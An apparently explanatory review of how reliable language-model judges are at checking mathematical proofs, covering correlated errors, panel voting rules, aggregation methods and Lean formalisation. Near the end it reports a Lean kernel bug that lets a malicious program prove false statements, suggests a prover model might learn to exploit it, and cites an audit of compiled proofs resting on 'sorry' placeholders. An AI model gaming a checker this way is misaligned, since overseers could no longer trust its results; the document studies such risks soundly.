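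*Preference Leakage* (2025), the source of the term, found that judges favoured student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. This happened when the judge and the data generator were the same model, when one had learned from the other (inheritance), and when they belonged to the same family. Suppose a small company trains its proof writer on proofs by GPT-5.5, then uses GPT-5.5 to compare it with a competitor's model. The judge may prefer the student's proofs even though it didn't write them, and readers couldn't tell from the company's name that the two models are connected. This preference can distort a benchmark even if the judge finds every mathematical error, for example if it gives extra marks for a familiar way of presenting a proof.

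Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six models answered medical questions about scans and other pictures. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them.

Some judges accept almost anything, and some models write particularly convincing wrong answers, so Jin and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusts for both. For all six judges, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

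When Jin and colleagues had the judges answer the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, the judges gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. This suggests a blind spot rather than recognition of their own style, which they might have recognised even with the names hidden. The models were fairly small and the task was medical, so the exact figures don't apply to proofs.

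This experiment also shows a weakness in the common safeguard of asking the judge to solve the problem before it reads the proposed solution. Doing so prevents the solution from influencing the judge, but the judge may make the same error on its own.

### What happens within model families

Evidence from proofs is less consistent. An and colleagues thought that the model in early versions of QED missed flaws in its own proofs because it reasoned the same way when writing and checking them, so they made verification more independent.

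But GPT-5.5 also both wrote and verified the proofs in the later runs, where experts accepted all 17 proofs that passed. This time the verifier didn't see the author's working and followed the staged checks described earlier. The evidence from both sets of runs is thin, but it suggests that the checking procedure can matter as much as the relationship between author and judge.

Xie and Wang (2026) compare judges in more detail in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* Their benchmark, VCoT-Bench, tests whether models can restore steps removed from proofs that computer programs behave correctly. A judge decides whether each restored step is equivalent to the original. Xie and Wang checked eight judges against their own decisions on 100 tasks and measured how often each judge wrongly accepted a step.

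| Judge | False acceptance, own family | False acceptance, other families |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 10.3% |

Four judges were more lenient towards their own family, three were stricter, and one made no false acceptances. Of Google's two Gemini models, one was more lenient towards its own family and the other was stricter. On average, the false-acceptance rate was only 1.6 points higher for a judge's own family.

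These differences may partly reflect how hard each family's mistakes are to spot. For example, Claude models might make subtler mistakes than others, and unlike Jin and colleagues, Xie and Wang didn't adjust for this. The judges could also compare each step with a correct one, so they had less need to rely on memory.

The table does show that a judge's family is a poor substitute for its measured error rate. If their error rates carried over, Claude Haiku 4.5 (5.0%) would have been a better choice than Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.3%) for checking Claude's output. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

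### Errors that coincide without shared training

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams each write a version of the same program, so that a fault in one version would show up as a disagreement with the others. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independent failures would have produced.

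Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later examined the faults in the programs. Some students had made equivalent logical errors, apparently because parts of the problem were hard. Others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. The students hadn't copied from each other, but they had probably learned programming from similar courses and books, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out shared training as a cause.

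Eckhardt and Lee had already explained mathematically why this should happen, in a 1985 paper. In terms of judges, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge accepts a particular flawed proof. This is higher for proofs with subtle errors. If two judges are chosen independently, then

chance that both accept a flawed proof = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate expected if errors were independent. The second is positive whenever some proofs are harder to judge than others, and independent training doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, with acceptance rates of 5% on easy proofs and 35% on hard ones, the terms are 0.20² = 4% and 0.15² = 2.25%, which add up to the 6.25% found there.

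Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods. For two kinds of judge, the formula becomes

chance that both accept a flawed proof = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if the same proofs are hard for both kinds of judge, but it can also be negative. Suppose one kind accepts 5% of flawed proofs in analysis and 35% in combinatorics, while the other does the reverse. If half the proofs come from each subject, each kind accepts 20% overall, but both accept only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75%, less than the 4% expected from independent errors.

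A judge trained on different data is therefore useful mainly if that training changes which proofs are hard for it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows that a different design may not change this either. It compares language models with Jev and the Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing out their reasoning. The tasks included marking essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria.

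The study checked how three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had judged the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on scaled ratings. They gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they gave that verdict on comparable items. For the Decider's confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors.

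Many of these apparent errors may come from the labels. On test sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that the raters had disagreed about. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew. The study proposes giving the same written criteria to untrained people. If they made the same errors as the models, missing conventions would be the likelier cause; if not, shared training would become more plausible.

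*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* describes a check of the answer key for its estimation questions, which flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%, so most of the shared error did not come from wrong answers in the key.

Judges from different developers could share blind spots because their post-training is similar. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then uses examples, ratings and rewards to shape its answers. If different developers all reward solutions that look confident and complete, their judges could learn to accept the same kinds of gaps in polished solutions, even if they had no training documents in common.

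Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training for reasoning, and their results suggest that post-training matters. Afterwards, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became more useful for judging other model families. The pre-training data hadn't changed, so that data alone can't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the models had started checking their own work while solving problems. The post-trained Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, and the DeepSeek models in 73%. The model has already missed any error left in such an answer, so asking it to check again is less likely to help. This would make a model poor at judging its own answers even if its training data contained no errors.

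### An experiment that would isolate training data

To measure the effect of shared data, researchers would have to change only the data. They could build two collections of text, A and B, with the same size and mix of sources but no documents in common. They would then choose a few hundred theorems. For half of them, A would contain a false version and B the true one, and for the other half the reverse.

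The next step would be to train several judges on each collection, with the same design, size and post-training. All of them would then judge the same flawed proofs, each of which relies on one of the false theorems. The results might look like this:

| Flawed proofs accepted | Theorem false in A | Theorem false in B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges trained on A | 45% | 25% |
| Judges trained on B | 25% | 35% |

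Judges trained on A accept errors from A at a rate 20 points higher than the other judges do, and judges trained on B accept errors from B at a rate 10 points higher. The average, 15 points, is the effect of having learned the same error. Averaging removes the influence of general leniency, which matters because the judges trained on A accept more proofs overall. Differences in difficulty also cancel out because both groups see the same proofs.

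The test would be more realistic if an author model trained on each collection wrote the proofs. It would also show how often a learned error appears in a proof. The researchers could then repeat the test with different amounts of overlap between the collections.

Several studies have carried out parts of this design. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* planted false rules in the training text, but tested which answers a model preferred, not how it judged another model's proof. *Double Trouble* (2026) made the right kind of comparison by replacing the documents two models had in common with a separate set for each, while keeping the amount of English training fixed. However, it measured the models' internal representations of language, not their errors. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models with the same training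 recipe but different random starting points failed on much the same prompts (correlation about 0.82), but these were failures to refuse harmful requests.

None of these three studies tests whether a judge misses an author's errors because both learned from the same text, so for judges of proofs, the link between shared data and shared blind spots is still mostly an inference. There is much stronger evidence that models share errors than for any explanation of why.

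The full-scale experiment would be expensive, and there may not be enough good mathematical text to train two leading models on separate collections. A cheaper version could start from one open model and add the planted theorems in later training. It would show whether a learned error affects both writing and judging, but not how much of the overlap between today's commercial models comes from their original data.

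### Choosing a judge when the data are undisclosed

The most useful measurement is the percentage of the author's flawed proofs that a candidate judge accepts. If a judge from the author's family accepts 12% of them and one from another family accepts 18%, the related judge is the better choice, provided it doesn't reject many more correct proofs. This rate already includes the effect of any blind spots the judge shares with the author, whatever their cause. A false acceptance rate measured on other models' proofs can miss that effect.

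This requires proofs that experts have marked as flawed, which may not be available in advance. An easier first test is to give the author and the candidate judges a few hundred problems with known answers and count how often each judge gives the same wrong answer as the author. Kim and colleagues use this measure, which a program can calculate without expert grading. The test can only narrow down the candidates, because a judge that avoids the author's wrong answers may still miss gaps in the author's proofs.

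Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a method that doesn't even need known answers. They collect models' responses to ordinary open-ended questions and compress them, much as a computer makes a zip file. If two responses have a lot of structure in common, compressing them together saves space. The distance between them is

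(compressed size of both together − smaller of the two separate sizes) ÷ larger of the two separate sizes

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400) ÷ 500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou also shuffle the characters in each response and repeat the calculation, so they can remove the part of the distance that comes only from length and the choice of characters.

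The study tested 38 models on ten sets of questions unrelated to the original responses. Pairs of models with more distant responses chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. The method may help in choosing between two equally accurate judges, but it is too weak to justify choosing a less accurate one. The results also don't show that a more distant model is better at finding errors in proofs.

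A judge's documentation can reveal connections to the author that the developer's name doesn't. The relevant details are which base model the developer started from, which models wrote any of the training text, and which models provided labels or rewards. Open models are more likely to come with this information. A judge connected to the author in any of these ways needs closer testing, but the connection alone isn't enough to reject a judge that performs well.

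If the developer won't answer and two candidate judges are otherwise equal, choosing the one from another company is a reasonable default. It shouldn't replace looking up the theorems a proof quotes, because a common misquotation may appear in the training data of every available judge.

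## Combining several verdicts

Many teams run several judges and combine their verdicts. The mathematical argument for this is more than two centuries old, and it depends on the judges making independent errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that the voters err independently. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%.

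If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes things worse.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two conditions, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. For example, a judge's repeated runs on a single flawed proof may be close to independent, but the judge may accept that proof more often than not. Averaged over many proofs, the judge may be right most of the time, but its runs tend to be wrong together on the same proofs.

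*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured the effect of majority voting with GPT-OSS-120B, which checked coding work against a list of criteria. On 19.8% of the criteria, the model was wrong in most of its nine runs. For these criteria, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, while a majority vote over seven runs was right only 2.4% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote over 16 runs graded olympiad proofs slightly worse than a single run, because the judges were consistently too generous.

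### The effective number of votes

A panel of judges with correlated errors carries less information than its size suggests. A formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent judges it is worth:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, averaged over all pairs. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of k judges' errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k, while the average of n independent judges' errors has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

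As the panel grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ φ.

| Average correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones.

### Nine judges worth about two

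In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "the shop closed early" neither follows from nor contradicts "the shop was empty at noon". The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators chose.

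The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and no panel, however large, would exceed about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their own error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Finding the best judge and measuring a panel's accuracy both require labelled items.

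All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. With independent errors, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The 1979 method for estimating error rates from agreement lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent simulation. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but made the panel worse on another.

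Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

### What carries over to proofs

Whether one sentence follows from another is often debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where the human annotators disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators chose the official label. Some of these shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that differ from the official label. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation between the judges' errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

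Judges' errors also coincide because some items are harder than others. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Shared training may not have caused the rest, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model.

These models replied with one word, while judges of proofs usually reason before they answer. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Reasoning doesn't necessarily make judges more independent, though the effect may differ on a long argument, where there is more to check.

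Kohli's figures also combine errors in every direction. Someone relying on a pass verdict needs the correlation between judges' errors on flawed proofs alone, which could be higher or lower. The formula and its ceiling apply to proofs, but the figure of 2.18 votes is specific to those nine models and that task.

### Majority vote or any objection

A panel can pass a proof if most judges accept it, or only if all of them do. Requiring unanimity suits proofs because a single real error invalidates the argument, no matter how many judges overlook it.

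Suppose each of five judges accepts 20% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. With independent errors, the chance that all five accept a flawed proof is

0.2⁵ = 0.03%

Now suppose that half of each judge's false acceptances come from a blind spot that all five share. They all accept the 10% of flawed proofs with that kind of error, so the panel passes at least 10% of flawed proofs under either rule. The cost of the stricter rule is the same as before. If false rejections are independent, the share of correct proofs that pass is

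0.9⁵ = 59%

| | Correct proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed, independent errors | Flawed proofs passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 5.8% | 11% |
| All five must accept | 59% | 0.03% | 10% |

If the five judges' errors are independent, a unanimous pass is extremely strong evidence that a proof is correct. If the judges share the blind spot, requiring unanimity accepts almost as many flawed proofs as a majority vote does, and it rejects two in five correct ones. A unanimous pass then multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 5.9 (59 ÷ 10), while a majority pass multiplies them by 9. In this example, a unanimous pass is stronger evidence than a majority pass only if the shared blind spot covers less than about 5% of flawed proofs.

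The five judges' errors on flawed proofs have a correlation of 0.44, which makes the panel worth 1.8 independent votes. Calculating 0.2^1.8 suggests that the panel would pass 5.5% of flawed proofs, about half the true figure. The effective number of votes describes the average of the votes, so the chance that all five judges miss the same error has to be measured separately.

False rejections can also be correlated, in which case the stricter rule rejects fewer correct proofs. If half of the false rejections fell on the same proofs, 72% of correct proofs would pass instead of 59%.

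### How the rules perform on real proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, 2025) ran one model repeatedly on olympiad proofs and compared majority voting with rejecting a proof if any run objects. Majority voting changed the results very little, while rejecting on any objection kept improving them as more runs were added. They explain that a single run often has a low chance of finding the error. If that chance is 30%, a majority of five runs rejects the proof only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five objects 83% of the time.

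Their best version also changes what each run examines. The model first reads the whole proof, then checks each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Most flawed proofs fail an early check, so the model runs the detailed checks mainly on plausible ones. On IMO-GradingBench, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 Mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

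Some of that fall may come from mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had passed and the models had rejected:

| Judge | Reviewed | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A lone objection is therefore worth checking carefully if it comes from a strong judge, but is usually wrong if it comes from a weak one. However, the review covered only one kind of disagreement, so it wouldn't have found any correct proofs that graders had failed.

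Requiring three cheap judges to agree made passes more reliable and results more stable, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. Unanimity was not the best rule overall, contrary to the prediction Grayzel had recorded.

An intermediate rule rejects a proof once a set number of judges object. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested such a "minority veto" with 14 models checking other models' outputs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid outputs. The veto caught more, but still only 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones.

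Close votes warrant extra caution. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven judges assess computer code. When the vote was close enough for one judge to decide it, the panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs, compared with 7.5% on other votes. It also accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs, compared with 39.1% on other votes. A close vote is therefore a good reason to have a person check a proof.

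Technical failures matter more under a strict rule. If software records a failed call as a rejection, as happened in *Viva La Vida*, one failure is enough to reject a correct proof. With 12 calls and a 2% failure rate, this would reject 22% of the proofs that every judge would have passed. The software should repeat a failed call instead of counting it as a vote.

Another way to reject fewer correct proofs is to collect every objection and then check whether each one is valid. The system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* has to confirm a flaw before it can reject a proof. It found the fatal error in all 10 flawed proofs and passed eight of the 11 correct ones. The three correct proofs it rejected depended on unstated conventions. One divided by quantities that specialists assume are positive but that the stated conditions allow to be zero. The test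 is small, but it suggests that a panel can stay sensitive to errors without letting every objection veto a proof. However, the confirming model can dismiss a valid objection if it has the same blind spot as the judges that missed the error.

### Twelve readings with eight sets of instructions

Naik and colleagues improved small judges by changing the instructions instead of adding other models. Their prompt ensemble has one model judge each proof 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. The specialised tasks include finding the first invalid step, comparing what the proof establishes with what the problem requires, and checking the conditions of every theorem. The proof passes if at least eight verdicts are favourable.

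A coding agent, Claude Code, searched for the prompts and the threshold by testing combinations on 200 graded proofs with GPT-OSS-120B. The team then chose among the best candidates using another 400 proofs. The resulting ensemble raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 percentage points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting but not GPT-5.2. The 200 proofs used in the search come from that test set, so results there may slightly overstate the ensemble's performance. The ensemble also helped on the two other test sets and with models it hadn't been tuned for.

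Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse, even though Naik and colleagues chose its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving the model separate tasks.

Suppose a model with a general prompt has a 20% chance of catching a particular missing case in an argument. Running that prompt more times will mostly add wrong votes. If a prompt that asks about missing cases raises the chance to 80%, most votes will be correct. Different prompts also make the model miss different errors, so their votes are less correlated than votes from repeated runs of one prompt.

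Rewording a question isn't enough to raise the effective number of votes. When Kohli rephrased the instructions and reversed the order of the possible answers, that number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Kohli made these changes for all nine judges at once and kept the task the same, while Naik and colleagues' prompts direct the model's attention to different parts of a proof.

The voting threshold still limits what a specialised prompt can do. A proof fails only if at least five of the 12 verdicts are unfavourable. If the general prompt accepts it all five times, at least five of the seven specialised prompts have to reject it. If a proof misquotes a theorem and only the theorem-checking prompt catches the error, the proof would pass 11 to 1. When only one kind of check is likely to find an error, examining that check's objection separately is safer than counting it as one vote among many.

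Varying the instructions also can't supply information the model lacks. The theorem-checking prompt relies on the model's recall of each theorem's conditions, so it won't catch a misquotation that the model learned as correct. The ensemble works best against habits such as filling gaps or repeating a flawed step, where the model can detect the error when prompted to check for it.

### Methods that allow for dependence between judges

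A panel can also discount agreement between judges that tend to err together. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 4.5, and a rejection divides them by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If two judges accept a proof, the third rejects it, and the odds started out even, independent judges would give

4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 2.5

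or a 72% chance that the proof is correct. If the second judge always copies the first, its vote adds nothing. The odds are then 4.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56, a 36% chance, so the better verdict is to reject.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, generalise this idea. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represents how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Applied to proofs, their most flexible version calculates

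log-odds of correct = starting value + a weight for each judge that accepts + an adjustment for each pair that both accept

If two judges often accept the same flawed proofs, the adjustment for that pair can be negative, so that their agreement counts for less. If the judges' verdicts depend on each other in the same way on correct and flawed proofs, the pair adjustments cancel out. A weighted vote is then enough, as long as the weights are estimated in a way that accounts for the dependence.

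They prove that ignoring dependence between judges can greatly reduce accuracy, even with unlimited judges. In their simplest example, there are two kinds of item to tell apart, and every judge accepts half the items of each kind, so a single verdict doesn't help identify the kind. But on one kind the judges nearly all vote the same way, whether for or against, while on the other they split about evenly. A method that assumes independence can't tell the two kinds apart, while one that uses how strongly the judges agree makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. They prove a similar result for judges that are each better than chance.

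They tested the method with ten judges on three tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Separate pair adjustments for each kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

Kohli found much smaller gains, mostly with methods that assume independence. The larger gains here don't contradict the finding that a panel may be no better than its best member, because beating a majority vote is easier than beating that member.

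The method doesn't need correct answers, but it needs many items that all the judges have assessed. The results above are based on between 1,000 and 3,000 items. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and the most flexible version estimates two numbers for each pair, one for each kind of item, so a simpler model is safer when there is less data.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume instead that judges' scores reflect both an answer's true quality and other shared influences, such as its length or style. Their method identifies patterns that affect many judges at once, selects one to represent quality, and weights the judges accordingly. In a set of conference reviews, one of the other patterns correlated with review length (0.49).

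One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on 11 of 12 datasets, but the choice of version matters. On one dataset, one version was right 69.5% of the time, a simple majority vote 62.6%, and the other version 54.3%.

The votes alone don't show which of the patterns shared by the judges reflects quality. CARE normally assumes that the strongest one does. This is doubtful for proofs, because every judge may respond more to a polished, confident presentation than to whether the argument is valid. If so, the method would learn to reward polish. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people when the assumption may fail.

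Neither study tested its method on proofs. If every judge accepts a certain kind of flawed proof just as it accepts correct ones, the flawed and correct proofs get identical votes, and neither method, nor any other calculation based on the votes, can tell them apart. Experts have to read some of the proofs that passed unanimously to estimate how many are flawed. If they read 60 chosen at random and find three flawed, the estimated error rate among unanimous passes is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.

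## Adding checks that are not language models

If every judge on a panel misses the same error, no method of combining their verdicts will reveal it. A check that is not a language model might catch it, because its mistakes have different causes.

| Check | How it can fail | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the checking program has a bug | Whether the written proof is right |
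| Computation | The program tests the wrong claim or misses the case that fails | Every case it didn't try |
| Human referee | The reader overlooks an error | Any step the reader took on trust |

### Proofs that a computer checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

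Lean would reject the flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n. That proof relies on the false claim that any number divisible by both 4 and 2 is divisible by 8. Mathlib's theorem about such products requires a proof that the two divisors have no common factor greater than 1, but 4 and 2 are both divisible by 2. Lean applies library theorems with all their conditions, so a formal proof can't leave one out.

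Lean's kernel didn't learn mathematics from text, so it can't have picked up a misconception from the same texts as a proof's author, but it can still have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even a false one. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model trained to get proofs past the checker might learn to exploit it.

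Code can also compile without proving anything. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that tells it to assume a result for now. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of one model's work on one benchmark, which rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on "sorry". Such proofs are easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to confirm that the whole project compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

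### Formal statements that say something else

If a proof passes these tests, the main remaining risk is that it proves the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

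A mistake that makes a formal statement impossible to prove would soon come to light, but one that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about sharing 12 candies among children who get 4 each. The answer is 3 children, but the formal version required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 6.

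Lin and colleagues turned this into a test. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be unfaithful to the problem. In October 2026 they applied the test to 626 school and competition problems that three open models had translated into Lean. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%. So at least 12% of the statements with an accepted proof (5.4 ÷ 46) were unfaithful.

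Further runs raised the share of statements the test caught from 5.4% to 6.1%. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the translating, the test caught 1.8%. These figures are minimums for the share of unfaithful statements, because the test can miss one that has only one provable answer or whose second proof the prover doesn't find.

Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers in a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Another collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections of this kind.

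### Asking a language model whether the statement is faithful

Models can be useful here. In the search by Browning and colleagues, models caught mistakes that expert reviewers had missed. But if a model's approval is the only evidence that a statement is faithful, the check is again subject to that model's blind spots.

Lin and colleagues gave 225 unfaithful statements to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both models called 187 unfaithful, but both also called 17 faithful. At most one judge accepted each of the other 21, so if their errors were independent, we would expect both to accept no more than about three:

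27.5 × 27.5 ÷ 225 = 3.4

Some of the excess may occur because certain mistranslations are harder to notice. When Lin and colleagues told the judges that Lean had accepted two answers and asked why, both changed their verdicts on all 17 cases, so they could recognise the mistakes once they had the formal evidence.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents *LeanTrail*, a tool that limits what the language model decides. The model compares the statement in the paper with the one in Lean, while an ordinary program checks whether the proof is complete. The tool was tested on 98 definitions and theorems from three projects, and it classified about 92% of them correctly with both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. With Gemini, 17.9% of the results that the tool reported as fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, the tool made no such mistakes, but it recognised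 only 52.4% of the results that were fully formalized. Only seven items were fully formalized, so these two percentages are very rough.

The difference can be small. In one mismatch from the test, the paper claimed that a single constant works in every case, while the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case. The same change turns the false statement "some number is larger than every whole number" into the true statement "for every whole number, some number is larger".

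Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any result reported as formalized before relying on it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) lists what to look for: added hypotheses, changed quantifiers (such as "for every" and "there is") and weakened conclusions. Trying extreme values, such as zero or an empty set, also helps because errors like the one in Fermat's theorem tend to appear there.

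### How far formal proof now reaches

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was too slow for routine use. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) used GPT-5 to write and check proofs, and planned to confirm the results in Lean. In November 2025 they warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet, because the Lean step was taking much longer than expected.

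In 2026, AI systems formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile them, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose written proof is more than ten thousand pages long. By October, Lean had also accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements Browning and colleagues had prepared.

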